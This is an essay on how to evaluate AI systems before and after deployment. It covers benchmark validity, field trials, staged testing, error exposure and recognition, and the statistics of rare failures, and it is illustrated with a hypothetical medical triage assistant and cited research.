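*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an organisation of social workers in American schools, who observe classrooms and ask a chatbot for questions that will help a teacher reflect. A social worker might tell the chatbot about a child who keeps biting his classmates. Six of the social workers helped define what makes a reflective question good, who might appear in a prompt and what kinds of behaviour it might describe. The researchers put these answers into a template and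 had language models write test prompts from it. They checked whether the prompts covered the situations the social workers had named, how much they varied, and whether their content and style resembled real requests. In interviews, the social workers consistently found these prompts more realistic than those a model wrote from a two-sentence description and some examples.

This work produces a test set, so careful attention to context can lead back to something like an exam. Six people judged whether a handful of prompts from each method were realistic. It is still unknown whether a chatbot that does well on these prompts helps any teacher.

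### Watching people use it

Learning what people do with a system requires letting them use it. *Reality Check* proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use the system over several sessions, days or weeks apart. The evaluators assign people to conditions at random, hide the assignment where they can, and collect surveys and logs. They then label what happened in each conversation, without judging whether each reply was "the right answer". Once red-teaming has exposed a failure, a field test can also show how often that failure occurs when nobody is trying to cause it.

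These field tests take place in a sandbox, a protected copy of the system, so they fall somewhere between a test set and real use. The sandbox makes them safer but less realistic. A participant pretending to have chest pain, for example, isn't frightened and has no reason to ignore the advice.

The American standards institute NIST combined the same methods in ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, which it launched in 2024 under Reva Schwartz. Each application goes through model testing to check what it can do, then red-teaming, then field testing with ordinary users. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for riskier situations. In one, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which tests whether it can withhold protected information.

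A randomised trial, such as the health service's follow-up with assignment by lot, adds a proper comparison, and medical researchers have run such trials with chatbots. Software companies do something similar in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a live product to randomly chosen users. An A/B test takes little extra work because the product records the results, but it measures only what the product records, usually clicks, return visits and ratings. A user who can't recognise bad advice may rate it highly.

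In a staged rollout, the organisation gives the system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but a lack of early problems is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If none of the first 1,000 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 300 of every 100,000 patients would be seriously harmed.

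So evaluators have to keep monitoring a system after its release. Singapore's AI safety institute, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), points out that a system's behaviour may shift as its connections to other software and its users' habits change. It recommends keeping the pre-release tests and deciding in advance what will trigger a new assessment. To set a pass mark, it suggests that evaluators list the failures they won't accept however good the system is overall, and for everything else compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products.

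### Will the result hold anywhere else?

Suppose the assistant does well in the health service's trial in Leeds, and a hospital in Lisbon wants to know what this means for its own patients. On Parker's view it may mean little, since the users and circumstances are different. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise warn against the "portability trap" of assuming that what works in one place will work in another. The argument for testing in context therefore seems to limit the value of each trial to the site where it was run. If so, every site needs its own trial, and most can't afford one.

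*CIRCLE* proposes to avoid this by having many sites measure the same constructs in the same way, so that differences between sites become informative. This is sensible, but it is only a plan so far. Singapore AISI concedes that results are difficult to compare across deployments and that shared reporting standards are still needed. In the meantime, knowing the linking mechanism behind a result offers some help. If the trial in Leeds worked because a nurse phoned back everyone whom the assistant told to stay at home, staff in Lisbon can check whether they have a nurse to do the same.

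An exam also has this problem. A system will get the same score in Lisbon because the questions are the same, but anyone deploying it there will still have to guess how patients will behave.

The objection is stronger for companies that build general-purpose models. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluation when the people who generate data and the people who use it are separate. Her case comes from microbiome research, but a company that releases a model to millions of people it doesn't know is in much the same position. It can test the most common uses but not all of them, so general tests are hard to avoid. A hospital or a rail operator knows its own purpose, so it has much less excuse for relying on general tests.

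### Slow tests and fast models

*CIRCLE* admits that its method is slower and more expensive than running automated tests. A rough calculation shows how much slower. Suppose that 4 per cent of patients who need emergency care stay at home without the assistant, and the service hopes to halve that to 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the number of patients in each group has to be about

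*n* = 7.84 × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

All of these must be patients who need emergency care. If one patient in twenty needs it, the trial has to enrol about 45,000 people. By the time the results are out, the developer may well have replaced the model.

There are two partial answers. The first is that some of what a trial finds concerns people and workplaces, which change more slowly than models do. If screeners accept the top names because they have only ninety seconds for each application, they will still have only ninety seconds when the model changes. The second is that the context brief, in which the evaluators record the workflow, the worries and the evidence they need, should remain useful when the model changes, as should the test cases built from it. The service can rerun those cases overnight and run new trials only for large changes.

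Still, a better model might behave differently enough to change people's habits, which would make the old trial's results misleading. A service that waits for a full trial of every version will never finish one, so it will have to approve some updates based on test sets. The objection therefore holds against relying on field evidence alone.

### Whose purpose?

A company could define its chatbot's purpose as cutting the number of calls to its help line, deploy one that exhausts people until they hang up, and report that it fits its purpose very well. The definition of adequacy for purpose allows this, because a model can be adequate for a bad purpose.

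Judging a system against a purpose brings values into the assessment, and some philosophers welcome this. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment arguably has to include goals beyond the pursuit of knowledge if it is to accommodate values. An answer key also contains values. When the doctors' panel decides that a doubtful headache belongs in the emergency department, it weighs the risk of a missed bleed against a wasted night, and patients who see only the score can't see that judgment. If the purpose is stated, they can at least object to it.

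Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people who stand to gain or lose from how the evaluators set the criteria, and they list job applicants among the groups that the hiring tool affects. But the stakeholders in their sample brief are the screeners, the hiring manager and a representative of the operations department, with no applicants. The brief is only a short illustration, but the same omission is easy to make when the deployer pays for the evaluation and chooses who takes part. Hutchinson and colleagues would also have evaluators ask whether a system respects human rights, the law and the people whose data went into it, whatever the deployer wants. Those checks limit what can count as fit, and a deployer who is free to skip them can define fit in almost any way.

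### When the logs measure something else

Systems in use produce a great deal of data, but treating that data as an evaluation can go wrong, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows for self-driving cars.

For years, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or the test driver took over. The number of disengagements per mile is an unreliable way to rank companies because it also depends on where they test. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets can have a lower rate than one that tests in a crowded city centre, even if its car is worse. The reports also left out simulations and testing on private roads or in other states. California's motor vehicle department says the reports record each company's activity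 and are not comparisons between companies.

The national road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes instead. Crashes are closer to what people care about, but early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and some companies learn more than others about what happened to their cars. The reports also don't include the total miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. If one company has 10 crashes in a million miles and another has 20 in ten million, the second has twice as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate.

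Lin and colleagues prefer a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with benchmarks for human drivers. The study measures crashes relative to miles driven, but its conclusion still depends on whether the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which Waymo drives. Severe crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

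These objections apply to starting from whatever the logs contain, not to observing systems in use. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators first state the claim they want to support, then specify the outcome that would show it, the number of opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions the claim covers, and how the data came to exist. The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues leave others to turn it into working protocols.

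Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the company operating a system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Outsiders could not have done the Waymo study from public crash reports, because those don't include mileage. Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data, and they want developers and regulators to decide what to record before a system goes into use. If the health service doesn't log how many patients ask its assistant about chest pain, it can count the ones who came to harm but can't calculate the rate.

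## The case for choosing the test by the decision it must support

California's disengagement reports are a fair record of each company's testing on public roads but a poor way to rank the companies' cars. Some researchers think every score is like this, and that nobody can call one valid or invalid until someone has said what they want to conclude from it and what they plan to do as a result.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

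The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. In a well-known paper, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argues that validity is a property of what a score means and of the actions that follow from it, rather than of the test itself. Suppose a history exam contains long, difficult passages, so that poor readers lose marks on things they know. The passages distort the score if the school wants to find out who knows history, but they belong in the exam if it wants to predict who will cope with a course that involves a lot of reading.

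Messick adds that realistic tests have this problem too, because a rich context often contains clues to the answer. The health service might replay last winter's patient questions and find that most of the emergencies came in at night. An assistant could then score well by treating any mention of three in the morning as a sign of danger.

The American standards for educational and psychological tests now define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) defends combining interpretation and use in this way. Some theorists instead hold a "correspondence" account, in which a test is valid if it responds to the quality in question, as a thermometer responds to heat, regardless of how anyone uses the result. A buyer does not need to settle this dispute, because on either account the buyer still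 has to justify a conclusion.

Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned the idea into a procedure. The tester writes down the intended conclusion and every assumption needed to reach it from the score, looks for evidence for and against each assumption, and then weakens the conclusion to fit the evidence. Kane compares the assumptions to the spans of a bridge. One bad span can make the bridge unusable however strong the others are, so testers should work on the weakest assumption. The health service would therefore probably waste money on another 300 written cases.

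### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's procedure to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the general form as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* the additional assumptions and *I* the conclusion. They then list conditions that would be enough to support each kind of conclusion. Suppose the assistant scored 90 per cent on the exam. On the way to a purchase, the service would take four steps.

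| Step | What the service concludes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The assistant would score about 90 per cent on more cases of this kind | The cases are independent of the assistant's training, come at random from one source and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other sets of cases | Performance stays similar across related tests, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
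| Conceptualisation | It is good at judging urgency | The cases capture the essentials of the task and cover its main varieties, and the scoring reflects success at it |
| Decision | The service should buy it | The rule for deciding reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups of patients fairly and does no damage to the wider system |

Statistical methods can handle much of the first step. With 300 randomly drawn cases, a score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The later steps need other kinds of evidence, and the last one also needs a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 60 of the 300 cases are emergencies. Assistant A misses 12 of them and recommends 12 unnecessary trips to hospital, which gives it a score of 92 per cent. Assistant B misses 3 and recommends 33 unnecessary trips, which gives it 88 per cent. But if one missed emergency is as bad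 as *r* unnecessary trips, the total harm is 12*r* + 12 for A and 3*r* + 33 for B. B is then the better choice whenever *r* is more than about 2.3, and most doctors would put *r* far higher than that.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their method to ImageNet. Researchers wanted to conclude from falling error rates that models were getting better at classifying images generally, and the scoring rule is one weakness in that inference. The rule gives a model full marks if any of its five guesses matches the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" score perfectly. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign scores zero, although all of these are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. Because the models' rankings held up on other image collections but their scores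 did not, Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the claim about progress only for rankings.

Conclusions drawn from low scores also need an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data to predict how American teenagers' lives had gone by the age of 15. The best model for school grades scored 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Better data might have allowed better predictions. The survey data had 12,942 features but covered only 4,242 families, and later interviews found causes that the survey had missed, such as the strong network of friends behind one girl's unexpectedly good grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data people usually have are likely to be poor, not that such outcomes are impossible to predict.

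All this is demanding, and Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that even stating the conclusion precisely can be hard. They also say that the consequences of being wrong should determine how much evidence is enough. This is sensible, but it leaves much of that judgment to whoever weighs the consequences.

### Compass and certificate

Koyejo calls the two most common uses of a benchmark the compass and the certificate. Builders use a compass to find out which of two models is better, while a certificate shows that a model is good enough to trust. The distinction goes back to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 separated formative evaluation, which helps people improve a programme while they develop it, from summative evaluation, which assesses at the end whether it works. A formative score can be inaccurate as long as it correctly shows which version is better, but a summative score has to show how good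 the programme is.

The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A developer who misreads a test used to guide development loses a training cycle, while a mistake in certifying a system usually harms people who had no part in the testing. Koyejo thinks problems arise when a score produced for one use is applied to the other without new evidence. For example, a developer might pick the better of two training runs by their exam scores, and the winning score might then appear in a sales brochure as "92 per cent accurate".

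The health service's choice doesn't fit neatly into either category. Patients will live with the result, but if the service has already decided to buy one of two assistants, it may need only a compass, a test that ranks them. Even then, it needs evidence that the ranking is reliable, since practice on the test can raise a model's rank.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people use scores in these two ways. It reports interviews with 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers could treat a better score as success in itself, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. The product and policy people usually wanted more, and often found even benchmarks built in-house for a specific task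 inadequate for important decisions. One said he gets very nervous when a colleague calls a model "launchable" because of a benchmark.

The interviewees also gave bad scores more weight than good ones. A bad score could stop a project (one interviewee called it a "hammer blow"), while a good score seldom got a model released. This makes some sense, because failing a fair test of a required skill is a reason to reject a model, while passing doesn't show that it meets the other requirements. But a low score can also come from a faulty answer key or a provider that cuts replies short, and then the test isn't fair.

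The study interviewed only nineteen people, some recruited through one another, so it can't show how common these habits are, and three people are very few to represent policy. Koyejo also co-authored the study, so the interviews are not independent support for his essay. One engineer trusted the compass less than Koyejo does. He compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

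### Testing in stages

If each decision needs its own evidence, one answer is to collect the evidence in order and stop when a system fails. Medicine has done this for a long time. In *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991), Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out six levels for judging a diagnostic test such as a scan:

1. technical quality: the pictures are sharp
2. accuracy: readers of the pictures can tell the sick from the healthy
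3. effect on diagnosis: the result changes what the doctor thinks is wrong
4. effect on treatment: the result changes what the doctor does
5. effect on patients: they do better
6. benefit to society: the improvement is worth what it costs

Success at one level is necessary for success at the next but doesn't guarantee it. An excellent scan for an untreatable disease can reach level 3 but no higher. The health service's exam is at level 2, the audit of what patients do is roughly at level 4, and the follow-up is at level 5.

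The claim that a tool must pass the lower levels of testing to help patients is less secure for a chatbot than for a scan. A mediocre assistant might help patients simply by persuading hesitant people to ring a nurse, but it would be rejected at level 2 if passing every level were required.

Reviewers have begun to arrange AI tests in a similar way. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts benchmarks for medical agents into three levels: single skills, tool use and dialogue, and the operation of a whole clinical system. It recommends judging readiness separately at each level, because a model that does well on a static test may fail badly when it has to use tools or keep track of long records.

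Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer a more detailed procedure. They divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Testers can check task assumptions, such as whether patients write the way the test cases do, by looking at conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, so testers cannot check them from conversations, however many they collect. In the one medical trial that Raman and colleagues analyse, each kind accounts for about half of the gap between test and use.

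The proposed BenchmarkCard is a form for making a benchmark's assumptions explicit. Its designers fill it in once, stating who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. A buyer then adds a column about their own setting. For the health service's exam, the designers would state that doctors wrote the cases and that the assistant's answer is final. The service would add that patients will describe their own symptoms and make their own decisions.

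In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, the same researchers describe four stages:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as real patients' messages.
3. Measure how far performance falls with those data, and improve the model or the data until the fall is small.
4. Decide which outcome assumptions matter most, and test them with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

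The method rests on a simple sum,

*R*_D(*f*) − *R*_B(*f*) = Σ Γ_a,

in which *R*_B is model *f*'s performance on the benchmark, *R*_D its performance in use, and each Γ_a the share of the difference that comes from one assumption. Raman and colleagues call the sum approximate, since each share can depend on the order in which testers relax the assumptions, and they use it to decide what to test first.

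Raman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that practitioners can safely deploy a model once the gap is small enough. A small gap means that the benchmark predicts performance in use. If the assistant gets half the cases wrong in both, the gap is zero, but nobody should buy it. Parts of the gap with opposite signs can also cancel out. If patients' vague descriptions lower the score by ten points and an alert nurse raises it by ten, the gap is zero only while the nurse is there. Raman and colleagues leave practitioners to decide how small the gap must be, and they say plainly that nobody has yet validated the cards.

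They answer the complaint about cost by saying that a few samples are enough to test the task assumptions. That is a fair answer for the first three stages, but the fourth may still require a trial like the one with 45,000 patients.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, want every medical benchmark to come with explicit claims, and hospital systems to test whether the benchmark supports them. These tests have to match when the model will be used as well as where. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that a model may depend on clues produced by the care itself. Suppose a model predicts serious infection partly from a doctor's order for a blood culture. It will seem accurate on hospital records but help little an hour before the order, when nobody suspects an infection.

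Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the bluntest version of the staged view in *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that benchmarks should be used only to find candidate models, and that justifying deployment requires prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start. In the abstract on the conference's website, which has a milder title, they say only that benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness. The milder claim is easier to defend, because how much a benchmark reveals depends on how many of the remaining assumptions somebody has checked.

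Both versions of the abstract also report that some models with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. This supports the second half of the argument but weakens the first, because if such models are common, a hospital that shortlists only the top benchmark scorers will miss some of the best candidates.

### What a regulator can do with this

Choosing the test by the decision it must support settles much of the disagreement between the policy researcher and the machine-learning researcher. Both can accept that a ranking can guide research without justifying the use of a model in patient care. They may disagree as much as before about how much field evidence a release needs.

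A rough calculation shows that the value of delaying approval for a trial depends on how likely the assistant is to work and whether the trial's result will still apply afterwards. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant prevents 50 serious injuries a year and a 20 per cent chance that it causes 150. Approving it now prevents 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10 injuries a year on average. A year-long trial that showed which was true would give up those 10. The regulator would then approve the assistant only if it prevented injuries, which gives an average of 0.8 × 50 = 40 prevented a year. The extra 30 a year would make up for the delay within four months. But if the developer replaces the model when the trial ends, and the result doesn't apply to the new one, the delay gains nothing. The calculation also relies on the 80 per cent estimate, and nobody knows how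 to derive that from a benchmark.

The European Union's AI Act requires some evidence about high-risk systems before they are sold and some afterwards. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system and collect performance data for as long as it is in use. Article 15 sets no numerical pass mark, and neither article requires the provider to show in advance that people do better with the system than without it. Under these two articles, much of the field evidence can arrive when people already rely on the system, so their safety depends on how quickly monitoring detects harm and someone acts on it.

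A regulator who has to decide before any use can still apply validity theory by making the company state its claim and all the steps behind it, then asking for evidence on the weakest step. Messick accepts that some evidence may be out of reach, provided there is a compelling argument that the rest justifies the use. That argument is easier to make for a small claim. The regulator might approve the assistant for 2,000 patients, with a nurse checking its advice the same day, and consider unsupervised use when those results are in. Koyejo mentions controlled and reversible deployment as an alternative to certification, and concedes that nobody really knows yet how to build a certificate for open-ended systems. Medical devices and aviation have certificates, but for much narrower purposes.

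A company can also abuse this approach by claiming very little, because the evidence only has to match the claim. It can sell the assistant "for general information only" and provide almost no evidence, even though customers will still ask it about chest pain. The regulator can prevent this by writing the company's claim itself, based on the uses it can foresee, before it looks at any scores.

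## Which errors each kind of test can detect

A regulator who has written down a company's claim needs a test that could show the claim to be false. If the claim is that an assistant gives parents safe doses of medicine, a test can reveal a wrong dose only if the assistant gives one during the test and the judge notices. *Exposure* is the share of test cases in which a given error occurs, and *recognition* is the chance that the judge notices it. People who favour answer keys worry mostly about recognition, because a parent who doesn't know the right dose can't spot a wrong one. Those who favour testing in the context of use worry mostly about exposure, because some errors occur only when somebody uses the system for a real purpose.

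### Two hundred questions about doses

Let *e* be exposure and *r* recognition. The chance that a single case produces a flag, meaning that the judge marks it as wrong, is *e* · *r*. For *n* independent cases,

*P*(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − *e* · *r*)ⁿ.

This is elementary probability, and software testers have used a version of it for decades. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, assume that testers notice every failure, so *r* is 1 and only exposure matters. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call recognition the "coverage" of an oracle. They think it may be reasonable to assume a perfect judge when a person examines every result of a short test. A test with thousands or millions of results needs an automatic judge, which can usually check only some of the conditions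 for a correct answer, so making a test bigger can make its judge worse.

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose in 2 per cent of its answers. A pharmacist's answer key reveals 95 per cent of these errors (the program that reads the replies misses a few), while parents notice 5 per cent. All three numbers are invented. In 200 answers, the chance of at least one flag is

- with the key, 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.95)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent
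- with parents as judges, 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Parents would need to see 3,800 answers to be as likely to detect the error as a test against the answer key. A busy service might reach that number in a week or two, so poor judges can still detect an error if there are enough of them. But by then the assistant would have given about 76 wrong doses to real families.

When exposure is zero (*e* = 0), the formula gives zero for any number of cases, so adding more doesn't help. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a man to go to the emergency department, and he decides to wait until morning. The reply would get full marks in a test of the model alone, because the error is in what the man does next, which the test doesn't include.

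The same happens when recognition is zero. If the pharmacist's key has the wrong dose for one medicine, an assistant that makes the same mistake passes every time. Regression tests in software have this problem too. They record what a program does today and fail if it later does something else. As *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out, such tests can't reveal faults that the program already had at the time of the recording. A health service that used last year's assistant as the key for this year's would likewise miss any errors the two share.

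*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a real fault in how researchers generated their test items. Larger samples, replication and a controlled experiment all failed to reveal it, and the researchers found it only by reading the items. When they put the same type of fault into a set of items with a built-in reference standard, an automatic check caught it with no extra effort. As the paper acknowledges, this is one fault in one pipeline, but reading fifty items by hand takes so little effort that testers should probably do it anyway.

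### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the 200 cases as independent. If the testers wrote 20 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the assistant and the judge treat all ten versions alike, they have only 20 independent cases. The chance of a flag with the pharmacist's key then falls from 98 to 32 per cent.

It also uses one value of *e* · *r* for every case, although some questions are much more likely than others to produce an error. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form for a fixed list of questions,

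1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the chance that one particular question produces the bad behaviour. To allow for an imperfect judge, each *p* has to be multiplied by the recognition for that question. The simple formula still works if the testers draw each question at random from the same large pool, with *e* · *r* as the average over the pool. It stops working if the developer changes the model halfway through.

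A further assumption is that every flag is right. Suppose 1% of parents who are given a correct dose question it. Among 200 answers, there would be about two false flags and, on average, 0.2 true ones, so only about one flag in eleven would concern a real error. Someone with a pharmacist's knowledge has to separate the true flags from the false ones.

A test can correctly flag a wrong answer without showing what caused it. The assistant may have misread the child's weight, confused two strengths of the same syrup or looked up an outdated leaflet, and each mistake needs a different fix. Frankl and colleagues recommend that testers say a test "exposed a failure" rather than "found a fault", because programmers can usually make the same failure disappear by changing the program in many different ways. The failure alone therefore does not determine which part was "the fault".

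### Failures that happen once in 10,000 answers

Suppose the assistant gives a dose that could kill a child once in 10,000 answers. Even a perfect judge has only a 2 per cent chance of seeing such an answer in 200 cases. In a million monitored uses, about 100 such answers will occur. If people report 5 per cent of them, the service can expect five reports, and the chance that it gets at least one is over 99 per cent.

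A reporting rate of 5 per cent is close to what researchers have found for medicines. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir, in which the median share of adverse drug reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and 95 per cent for serious reactions. Chatbot errors may not follow the same pattern, and in some ways they may be harder to report, since a parent has to suspect the advice rather than the illness.

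The studies also varied widely, and in the middle half of them between 82 and 98 per cent of reactions went unreported. Five reports could therefore mean 28 dangerous answers or 250. This is why the regulatory guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

The five reports may also be hard to find. If one user in a thousand wrongly reports a harmless answer, the five will be mixed in with about a thousand false reports. Medical screening has the same problem with rare conditions. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives one false positive for every 13,000 healthy people, the share of positives who have the condition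 drops to 4.9 per cent.

So the arithmetic favours real use for rare failures, but only if someone competent reads the reports.

### Raising exposure on purpose

Testers can also look for trouble before release, without waiting for reports. Frankl and colleagues contrast debug testing, in which testers choose inputs that they expect to cause failures, with operational testing, in which the inputs occur as often as they will in use. If a debug test hits the failure with probability *d* and an operational test with probability *q*, then for the same number of tests, debug testing is better at finding a single failure whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If the two kinds of test cost different amounts, and the budget pays for *T*_D debug tests or *T*_R operational ones, the condition for rare failures becomes approximately

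*d* · *T*_D > *q* · *T*_R.

For instance, a pharmacist might guess that the assistant has trouble with premature babies and write 20 questions about them. If the assistant gets the dose wrong on 20 per cent of such questions, the answer key has about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one error, slightly better than with 200 ordinary questions. Red-teaming relies on the same idea.

However, the tester no longer knows how often the failure will occur in use. The system got a fifth of the pharmacist's questions wrong, but perhaps one parent in 5,000 asks about a premature baby. Frankl and colleagues add that debug testers can spend their time fixing failures that almost never happen in practice, while operational testing tends to find the most frequent ones first. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which applies the distinction to self-driving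 cars, notes that operational testing can even be better at finding bugs.

Two recent methods try to find rare failures while still estimating how probable they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with randomly generated prompts, keep the share that produced the worst behaviour, generate new prompts near those, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth twice and 30 of the next 100 prompts produce a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 per cent. The method gave estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they tested it on overlong and repetitive replies, which a program can easily recognise, and their prompts are strings of word fragments that the method picks by geometry. They warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

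A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that produces no dangerous instructions in one attempt may still produce them once in a thousand. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of questions and used the rise in the highest ones as the set grew to predict the risk for larger sets. When they predicted from 900 questions to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean ten children poisoned a year rather than one. They also based the forecasts on only the ten highest probabilities in the test and assumed that later questions would be of the same kind as the earlier ones.

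### When nothing goes wrong

A system can pass a test without a single flag and still be unsafe, so it is useful to work out how high its failure rate could plausibly be. If the true failure rate is *p* and the judge notices every failure, the chance of *n* cases without a flag is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The result is known as the *rule of three*: if there are no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event with an operation, provided that they have performed it more than 30 times.

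After 200 answers with no wrong dose, the rate of wrong doses could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. To lower this limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 such answers.

That limit assumes a judge who notices every error. If the judge notices only a fraction *r* of errors, the rule limits *e* · *r*, and the limit on the error rate *e* is 3/(*n* · *r*). For the pharmacist's key, the limit rises only from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent. For parents, who notice one error in twenty, it is 30 per cent, so even if all 200 parents are satisfied, nearly a third of the answers could still give a wrong dose.

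When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. Bertolino and Strigini raise the same doubt about software, where a long run of successful tests may mean that the program is good or that the tests are bad at finding faults. One way to tell is to plant errors. The health service could show volunteers 100 replies with doses it knows to be wrong, count how many they question, and correct the doses before anybody goes home. This would measure *r*, although volunteers who suspect a trick may read more carefully than parents do at night.

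In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a calculation of this kind for new types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed that there were at most ten new types, and that their auditing procedure would recognise any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They wanted a 95 per cent chance of detecting every new type more frequent than a certain threshold. With about 700,000 sampled replies, that threshold was 0.00286 per cent, or about 20 expected occurrences. The rule of three would have given 0.0004 per cent, because it requires only one occurrence for detection. The higher threshold allows for auditors missing some occurrences, but it is still valid only if they never overlook a type that appears ten times. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million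 conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The formula gives a chance of about 10 per cent, even with a perfect judge.

### When the harm also happens without the assistant

All of this assumes that a competent judge can tell from one case whether something went wrong. Often nobody can, because some feverish children get worse no matter what advice their parents receive.

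*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* examined the safety of a painkiller. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected some liver problems in these patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

With a comparison group, nobody has to recognise a single error. The testers only count how many people in each group came to harm. This is the great strength of the follow-up, and it is expensive when the harm is rare. Suppose that 2.0 per cent of patients have a serious complication without the assistant and 1.8 per cent have one with it. The formula that gave about 1,140 people per group for a fall from 4 to 2 per cent, again with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, now gives

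*n* = 7.84 × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.018 × 0.982] ÷ (0.020 − 0.018)² ≈ 73,000.

The difference is a tenth as large as before, and because the formula divides by its square, this alone multiplies the number of patients needed by 100, though the lower complication rates reduce that somewhat. Yet a fall of 0.2 percentage points would spare 2,000 people in every million a complication. A trial with 5,000 patients in each group, which most hospitals would find enormous, would have about an 11 per cent chance of detecting that fall, so a negative result would be very weak evidence against it.

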